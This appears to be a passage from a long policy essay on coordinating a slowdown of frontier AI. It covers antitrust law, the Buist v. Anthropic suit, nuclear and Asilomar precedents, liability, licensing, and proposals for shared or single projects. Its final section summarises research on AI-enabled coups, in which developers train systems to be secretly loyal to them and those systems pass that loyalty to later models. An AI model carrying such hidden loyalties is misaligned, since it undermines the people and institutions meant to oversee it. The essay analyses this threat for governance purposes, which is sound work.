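| Developers may not use a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days | It waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| The government can block models that pass certain thresholds of capability unless safety has improved to match | It delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks |

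Nothing in the left-hand column is federal law, and no law requires Anthropic to continue the measures in the right-hand column. It could withdraw them, as it withdrew its pledge to pause. Now that its shares trade publicly, it could face a fraud suit for lying to investors about keeping a promise, but not for openly dropping one.

The rest of the plan depends most on embedded evaluators, because a company has no reason to trust that its rivals are keeping to an agreed limit on the pace of development if nobody checks. Amodei wants the evaluators to confirm that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.

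The 14-day wait shows what checking such a promise would involve. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise, which covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". During the wait, Anthropic will not use the new model for research aimed at making future models more capable. An evaluator would have to establish when training ended, whether the model advanced the frontier, and whether a given experiment was meant to improve capabilities or safety. Someone inside the company could find this out from computer logs and conversations with staff, but an outsider with only the finished model could not. Rivals would also have to believe the evaluator, so the dispute over METR's independence affects whether companies can rely on this kind of assurance from each other.

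### How much anyone slowed down

Anthropic paused general releases in November and postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It made these decisions on its own, as OpenAI did when it slowed some training before releasing Astra, and their rivals did not stop. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates how long such measures would delay AI development. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay these milestones by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks. The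 six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is somewhat too low.

The delays are short because research continues. During a waiting period, researchers can still use the previous model, so they fall behind by roughly the length of the wait. When a company postpones a training run, its staff can spend the time improving the methods the run will use. All of Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the legal wait also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

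Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. He supposes that extremely dangerous models are six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

Investors do not seem to have expected the measures to hurt Anthropic much either. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but shares in a company that was giving up much of its lead would normally fall.

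### Why an agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output, which let companies charge more by selling less.

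An agreement to stop training or releasing models looks much like a limit on output. An agreement only to improve models more slowly is less clearly a limit on output, because customers could still buy as much AI as before, but they would get a worse product for their money. Competition authorities have treated agreements to hold back improvement as illegal even when nobody fixed a price. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

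Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that would have protected the public, the AI companies would be holding back technology that might endanger it. American courts may not accept this distinction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethical rule that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. Without considering whether they were right, the court called their argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public.

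AI companies could argue that their case is different, because unsafe buildings mainly endanger the people who use them, while an AI catastrophe could harm people who never bought or used an AI product. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause with a clear trigger. But he points out that a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, with damages of three times the actual loss and separate suits by state attorneys general. Many would advise against signing an agreement, even if they expected to win.

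A company's legal risk depends on the form of the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that, when one model fails, other developers stop work on similar models too. The paper describes four versions of this scheme, which Felstead assesses.

| Version | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may carry on |
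| Developers agree with each other to pause | High, and a court may refuse to hear any justification | Stronger, if they can check and punish each other |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work | Similar, if all the leading developers sign |
| A law requires developers to test and pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Strongest, if the government enforces the law |

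The second version shows the difficulty best, because the penalties and inspections that make a pact work are also strong evidence that competitors have made an agreement. Designing the pact well therefore makes it easier for somebody to sue the companies over it.

Competition law allows companies to watch each other and respond independently. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI sees this and decides on its own to slow down too, neither has broken section 1. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves in this way, without a contract. But a public statement can be illegal if it invites a rival to coordinate. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to tell its only major rival how they could end a price war. The FTC treated this invitation as unfair competition even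 though the rival had not accepted it.

### Ways to get permission

Companies may jointly ask the government for a law that limits competition. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case in which railroads had campaigned for laws to hamper the trucking industry. Amodei and Altman can therefore campaign together for a legal limit on how fast companies develop AI, but they can't agree to follow such a limit before Congress passes it.

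The protection for lobbying does not always cover efforts to influence private bodies that set standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit paid for 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that this was not protected lobbying, although many governments copied the association's code into law. If AI companies wrote common safety standards that happened to exclude a rival, they might not be protected either.

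Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC is the quickest way for companies to get permission to cooperate. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. The Lawfare article draws on *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), which also considers joint testing, shared information and pooled resources. These are easier to defend than a pause because they do not directly limit what anyone sells.

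Companies would know from guidance when federal officials would sue, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Encouragement from officials would not prevent those lawsuits either. In 1940 oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that the government had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled that officials could not grant immunity this way. The voluntary White House Accord would therefore probably not protect an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

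Two existing laws offer companies more protection from antitrust suits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners register with the government. This suits shared safety research, but not an agreement to limit output. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the government used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It could perhaps also be used for an agreement to slow AI development, but only if the president wanted a slowdown.

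Congress could also order developers to stop at certain thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four plaintiffs subscribe to AI services. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they come from Florida and California. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California, and want to represent other customers. They ask for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

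The plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance and Lehane's statement as confirmation. They cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that the companies intended to go ahead. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger.

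Lehane's statement probably helps the plaintiffs most, because it describes cooperation that had already happened. But it also complicates their account. If OpenAI had been working with the other two for several weeks by mid-September, the work began before the essay that supposedly proposed it. The companies may have been doing joint safety research, which is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down.

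The plaintiffs also have to show what the companies agreed to. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such complaints to contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Praising an essay does not commit a company to a speed, a start date or a penalty. Customers must also show that they lost something. If the companies kept improving their products as fast as before, it is hard to show that subscribers paid too much.

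The companies' best defence may therefore be that they never actually slowed down together. No court appears to have ruled on the complaint as of early December 2026, which is normal for an antitrust case filed in September. Even a suit that fails can discourage companies from making more specific promises while it is pending, because their lawyers will not want executives to supply the details that the complaint lacks.

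### Too much protection or too little restraint

An agreement to slow down can raise suspicion of a cartel whether or not AI is dangerous. Suppose each of four leading developers earns 30 from its customers and spends 20 of that on training its next model, mainly to keep its market position. If all four halve this spending, they keep their positions and each company's profit rises from 10 to 20. Customers get slower progress, and smaller rivals face companies with more cash. The four would gain from this even if AI posed no danger, so outsiders can infer little about the danger from their willingness to sign.

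*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", though it also proposes ways to hold safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public. Trent writes that in this debate the word "frontier" functions "like a moat" around the companies already there.

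The effect on smaller companies depends on which rule the government adopts. A speed limit at the frontier holds back the leader most and lets others catch up, so it is a poor way to protect the leader. Risk assessments, audits and permanent evaluators weigh more on small companies, which pay nearly as much for them as large ones do. A law could avoid much of this effect by applying only to developers whose models pass a high threshold. Private rules lack this safeguard, because the companies that write them also choose the threshold.

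Other critics fear the plan will change almost nothing. Lifland supports the risk assessments, the tests and the embedded evaluators, but thinks many years of slower progress are needed to make the risk very small. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so he expects a safe slowdown to require an international agreement. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious. If negotiations failed, they would resume the research and go as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as impossible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states might take the lead and that careful companies can build AI safely.

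Amodei would let the government block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Lifland supports this power but acknowledges that, under current science, officials would often have to make contested judgements to apply it. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument, although companies could still misreport what they use the chips for.

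In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a race to the top is not worth having if it also speeds up AI. But he agrees with Amodei that any federal law should let states set stricter rules for frontier AI.

These complaints conflict. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's voluntary measures have delayed progress for customers by a few weeks at most, which weakens the charge that the measures serve a cartel. A stronger pact would do more for safety but would also be more useful to a cartel. Outsiders would then need a way to tell which purpose it served, such as public evidence of how the companies used the extra time.

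### How nuclear operators police each other

American nuclear companies have restrained each other for more than four decades. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, they feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all of them. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

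INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other companies, who know where to look for problems. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and shares the grade with the other companies' chief executives but not the public. Executives whose plants get poor grades have to face peers who know about them. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and uses the grades in setting premiums, so companies with poor grades pay more for insurance.

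Peer pressure was not always enough. Through the mid-1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its operator, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote to the company's directors that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's two most senior executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees considered the regulator's power in the background essential to INPO's influence.

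Emergency shutdowns, a sign of trouble at a plant, became much rarer in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators earn more when their plants run without interruption.

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear. Amodei urged every developer to behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they risked little by showing each other their mistakes. An AI developer that lets a rival's engineers inspect its work may lose its best ideas. Embedded evaluators who work for none of the companies avoid this problem, but they lack the insurer and regulator that supported INPO. INPO also raised the standard of work in a business that each company wanted to expand, and never asked its members to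 produce less electricity. Raising standards is easier to defend in court, and to justify to a board of directors, than limiting output.

### The moratorium before Asilomar

Molecular biologists did briefly stop some experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments with DNA from animal viruses.

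They also announced an international meeting to decide what to do next. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed to lift most of the moratorium but keep a few experiments off limits. They also agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, so riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules for everyone it funded.

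Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium during its seven months. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and their scientists knew each other and depended on a few public funders. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments and left researchers plenty of other work. They also knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the moratorium.

Competition soon tested the rules that followed. In 1977 several laboratories were racing to copy the gene for insulin, which promised prestige and profit. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it as safe. They said they later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The breach seems to have harmed nobody, but it came within about a year of the rules, and the competition was much milder than it is between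 AI companies.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. They had focused on laboratory accidents and largely left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Many of their original fears later appeared exaggerated, and the government relaxed the rules within a few years. A moratorium run by insiders may thus end for good scientific reasons, but the insiders also choose which dangers to consider.

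### What would make a pact hold

An agreement to slow down is easier to keep when it has few parties, because each can watch the others and knows that its own conduct matters. Four or five American companies could probably keep one. But a long pause would let Chinese developers catch up if they were left out, and including them would require international verification, which companies cannot provide for themselves.

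A pact depends as much on how quickly the parties can discover cheating as on how many parties there are. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from the first table arrive every month. Two companies that keep a pact earn 4 a month each. A secret cheater earns 5 until its rival finds out, after which both race and earn 2. If the pact lasts *T* months and discovery takes *k* months, a company gains by cheating from the start when 5*k* + 2(*T* − *k*) is more than 4*T*, or when *k* is more than two thirds of *T*. A cheater would have to stay hidden for more than eight months in a one-year pact, but only for more than two in a three-month pact. Discovery takes longer when companies keep models in-house, which is why Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy can destroy restraint.

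A fixed end date creates another opportunity to cheat. If discovery takes three months, either company can start cheating nine months into the one-year pact and gain 3 points before anyone can respond. Each may expect the other to do this and start earlier. To prevent this, the pact needs a penalty of more than 3 points that still applies after the pact ends.

Companies would have trouble imposing such a penalty themselves. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of dress designers who had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. It rejected their defense that they were protecting themselves against a wrong. AI companies that persuaded chipmakers to cut off a developer for breaking a pact would risk a similar ruling, so the penalty has to come from a government or from a contract that a government has approved.

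A pact could instead end when the companies meet a condition, such as showing that they can reliably detect deception in their newest models. This ties the pause to its purpose and makes its last month harder to predict. But companies may disagree about whether they have met the condition, and a company with a new model ready to sell has a strong incentive to conclude that they have, so someone without a stake in the answer would have to decide.

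## Changing the rewards from outside: liability, licensing and joint projects

An agreement between rivals lasts only as long as each chooses to keep it. Courts and governments can change what a company gains by rushing, whether or not it trusts its rivals. They can make the company pay for accidents, stop it from selling a dangerous model, take part of its profits, or replace several competing projects with one. All of these measures give more power to judges, officials or a single developer, who have their own interests.

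### Making companies pay for accidents

Liability lowers the payoff for rushing, much as a regulator's fine would in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Courts enforce liability when victims sue, so no official has to judge in advance whether a model is safe.

Suppose a month of extra testing costs a company $300 million in profit and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%. A second month would cost the same and cut the chance to 0.3%. The company is worth $80 billion and cannot pay more than that.

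| Average saving | If the accident does $80 billion of harm | If the accident does $2 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| To the public, from the first month | $400 million | $10 billion |
| To the company, from the first month | $400 million | $400 million |
| To the public, from the second month | $160 million | $4 billion |
| To the company, from the second month | $160 million | $160 million |

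The company tests for only one month, whichever accident it faces. For the smaller accident, this is also the best choice for the public. For the larger one, a second month would save the public $4 billion on average, but the company ignores most of that because it would go bankrupt long before paying for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A close race makes the problem worse. If waiting also let a rival take $200 million of business, the first month of testing would cost the company $500 million, and it would not test at all.

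Victims also have to prove their case. A developer could argue that a criminal user caused the harm, or that it took as much care as its competitors. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, recommends that Congress settle in advance who is liable for AI accidents rather than leave the question to years of lawsuits.

A statute would make liability more predictable, but companies could lobby for exemptions or a low limit on damages. Even without a new law, a developer can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, or settle claims on condition that the victims keep quiet.

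### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, when the American nuclear industry was still small, companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on the damages they could owe, and they obtained one. Insurers would together cover only $60 million per reactor, while the 1957 government study that estimated an accident could kill 3,400 people also estimated that it could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, operators bought the $60 million of insurance, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody had to pay more than that. In the worst case, victims would have recovered about 8% of their property losses.

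Congress meant the act to last ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. It has also changed who pays for accidents. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore loses money when another has a serious accident, and so has a financial reason to support the industry's peer inspections.

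The total is still small next to the cost of a major disaster. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. Japan had set no limit on an operator's liability, but Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the plant, could not cover the cost. The government took control of the company in 2012. The public bears most of the cost of the largest accidents whether or not the law limits liability.

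Compulsory insurance can still help with smaller accidents. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers set prices from records of past accidents, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Even for nuclear power, estimates of how much the Price-Anderson liability limit saves each reactor have ranged from $600,000 to $22 million a year. Insurers also compete for customers, so they may be tempted to go easy on a large developer, just as garages are tempted to go easy on drivers.

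In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests a way to make companies pay for catastrophes they could never afford. Courts would add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company had risked a much larger one. Suppose careless releases cause 100 small accidents for every $2 trillion catastrophe. The company above could pay only $80 billion, leaving $1.92 trillion uncovered. If a court added a hundredth of this, or $19.2 billion, to the damages for each small accident, the company would face the full expected cost of its carelessness while it could still pay.

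However, no court knows the real ratio, and the company's lawyers would dispute any estimate. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages can rarely exceed nine times the actual harm. The method fails, too, if no smaller accidents happen before the catastrophe.

### The laws in force

Rules on testing can take effect before anyone is hurt. In December 2026 the main ones are as follows.

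| Rules | What the largest developers have to do | Who enforces them | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test their most capable models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents | The European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sales |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and disclose critical incidents, usually within 15 days | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
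| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, but disclose incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The White House process | Officially nothing, though the government asks for early access to models | The White House and the Commerce Department | None in the order that set it up, though the government has used export controls |

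The size of the fines matters for the race. In the example above, the company loses $300 million by waiting a month, so a fine of $1 million will not change its mind. With annual sales of $40 billion, it could face a European fine of $1.2 billion. Waiting would then be cheaper if the company thought a fine of that size was more than 25% likely. The European law also lets the Commission take a model off the market, which could cost a company more than the fine.

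But the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, so it may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Those models matter a great deal if AI is speeding up its own development. SB 53 does better on this point because it requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. But it does not let the state block a model, and companies choose most of the safety standards they promise to meet.

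The New York legislature had passed a stronger bill, with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's changes removed the ban and reduced the fines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's similar SB 315 as transparency laws. He says Anthropic helped pass them but that it is now time for binding rules.

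State laws also face federal opposition. According to Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the December 2025 order that directed the Justice Department to challenge these laws also directed several other agencies to act, including the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may make state officials more cautious about enforcing it.

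### How a voluntary review came to resemble a licence

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order also provides for a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

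Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the process is voluntary only in name, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a technology think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints a CNBC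 story.

The power to hold back a model changes a company's payoffs more than any fine in the table above. A developer that expects officials to block an unsafe model gains nothing by finishing it early. But this works only if officials base their decisions on safety, and outsiders have little way to tell whether they do. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration completed its framework for the reviews in August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

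Secrecy can also favour the largest companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly not seen them. A company that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them. However, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the administration planned to exempt cheaper open models from the review. Smaller developers may therefore avoid the burden altogether.

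A president could use the same power for private ends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who clears a model from a company his family has invested in while holding back a competitor's, or who gives his own party early access before an election. It has no evidence that either has happened. Such favouritism would be easier to hide if the people who test models answered to the president's staff. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that employees of the Commerce Department's testing centre were answering informally to a White House office.

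The government's other main initiative, the White House Accord, barely changes the payoffs, because a company that ignored it would risk only some embarrassment if someone found out. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, besides safety controls and audits, the accord covers oversight by company boards. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and that the companies need not publish their audit results.

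### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers at the industry's expense and under the supervision of a federal agency. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a similar body for AI that would work roughly as follows:

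- It would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not it was open.
- Developers would voluntarily hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.
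- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

A waiting period that applies to everyone reduces the reward for rushing, since a company cannot get ahead by skipping it. But developers could still use a new model internally during the 30 days to help build the next one, so the race would continue out of customers' sight. The power to coordinate a slowdown would go further, though Hassabis does not explain who would decide to use it.

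Most of the money would come from the companies. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former government AI officials, compare this to credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for. They note that FINRA tries to protect its independence by having more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Bernard Madoff had sat on the board of its predecessor, and in 2009 a committee that FINRA itself appointed found that its examiners had missed chances to look into his fraud.

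Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the industry pay for the standards that define a safe model, that companies pay for shared testing equipment, and that public-interest organisations run the tests. Companies would have to commit funds and access for several years, so that none could quietly withdraw either after a bad result. These changes resemble the reforms that worked in Gujarat and would protect evaluators better than one or two board seats would.

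The familiar objection that regulation helps the leading companies, raised in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, applies here too. Hassabis's plan partly answers it by exempting every model below the frontier. But a start-up would lose its exemption just as its models became good enough to threaten the leaders, and developers would help to design the early tests. A 30-day wait is still a small burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The greater risk is that the leaders would influence where the thresholds lie or what counts as passing.

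Amodei would make tests for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research compulsory from the start. His plan allows licensed private companies to do the testing. If developers could choose among these testers, the testers would compete for their business much as New York's garages compete for drivers, so a government that used private testers would do well to assign them itself.

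Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed watchdog to be working by the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The Trump administration drafted an order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had made no further progress.

### Sharing the prize

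Companies have less reason to race if the winner keeps less. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity. Profits count as extraordinary if they are large relative to world output. For example, if world output were $100 trillion and a company had to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of that, it would owe nothing on a profit of $500 billion and $800 billion on a profit of $5 trillion. A company that considers such profits unlikely expects to lose little by signing, so the best time to ask is before any company is close to making them.

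The RAND model of a race between two countries can show the effect, since the same arithmetic applies to companies. With the same numbers as before, a company gains 24 by accelerating when its rival does not. If the winner had to give away 30 of its 100, that gain would fall to 15. If the expected loss from accidents and misuse were 20, the clause would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

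But the clause takes only money, so it does not reduce the wish to be first for fame or power, or the belief that a rival would handle the technology worse. A court would also have to enforce the clause as a contract against a company that might by then be the most powerful in the world. Long before that, the company could move its profits into an affiliate that had not signed it.

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it adopted what it called a "capped-profit" model. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and the rest would go to its non-profit. OpenAI dropped the cap because it needed capital to compete. Its restructuring in October 2025 replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment depend on that restructuring. The non-profit still benefits if the company does extremely well, because its stake comes with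 a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The money can also corrupt those who receive it. In 1998 American cigarette companies agreed to make yearly payments to the states, which had sued over the cost of treating smokers. Five years later an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 states then asked the court to reduce the bond. Governments that relied on an AI company's windfall would have the same reason to protect the company.

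### One project instead of several

A government could also end a race by reducing the number of competitors. In the models above, mergers or a cautious public project can reduce the danger in some conditions. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such a programme might end the contest between American companies, but China would also take it as a sign that the contest between states had begun in earnest.

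An international project could address both. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single institution that would do all the world's most advanced AI development, while governments banned it everywhere else. In the RAND formula, the gain from accelerating depends on the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's. If members shared the results equally, that difference would be zero and no member would have a reason to hurry. Governments would still have to enforce the ban, and they would have the same problems counting chips and finding hidden research as they would under a treaty.

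Powerful countries are unlikely to accept an equal vote. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the think tank Forethought, therefore suggest Intelsat as a model. This consortium, which several Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, weighted votes by investment. The United States began with about 61% of the vote but needed some support from other members for important decisions. These terms might attract American allies but would appeal less to China, which would have to trust a project that the United States could dominate.

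Partners in a joint project can also lose their share. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain merged its work on the atomic bomb into the American project. In 1946 Congress cut off nearly all cooperation, and Britain built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A country that expected similar treatment would keep its own team in reserve, and the race could quickly restart.

A less drastic option is a public developer that works alongside private ones and moves carefully. The legislators funding it might ask why it was always behind, which would give it the same reason to rush as the private developers. A public project that became the only one would have a further problem, because the government would be judging the safety of its own work, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

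Companies can also promise to merge. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. The promise would typically take effect once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, and if it were losing the race, it would have an incentive to decide that the rival did not.

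### Who could check the winner

The main objection to a single project is that it could give a few people so much power that no one could take it back. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove the need for their cooperation.

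A hypothetical example illustrates how strong the check can be. If a plot needs 100 people and each is independently 95% likely to obey, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other 10 all obey is about 60%.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. A developer's leaders could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the models they help build. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Sole access would be almost certain if a single project were well ahead of the rest, and unlikely if several developers were of similar strength.

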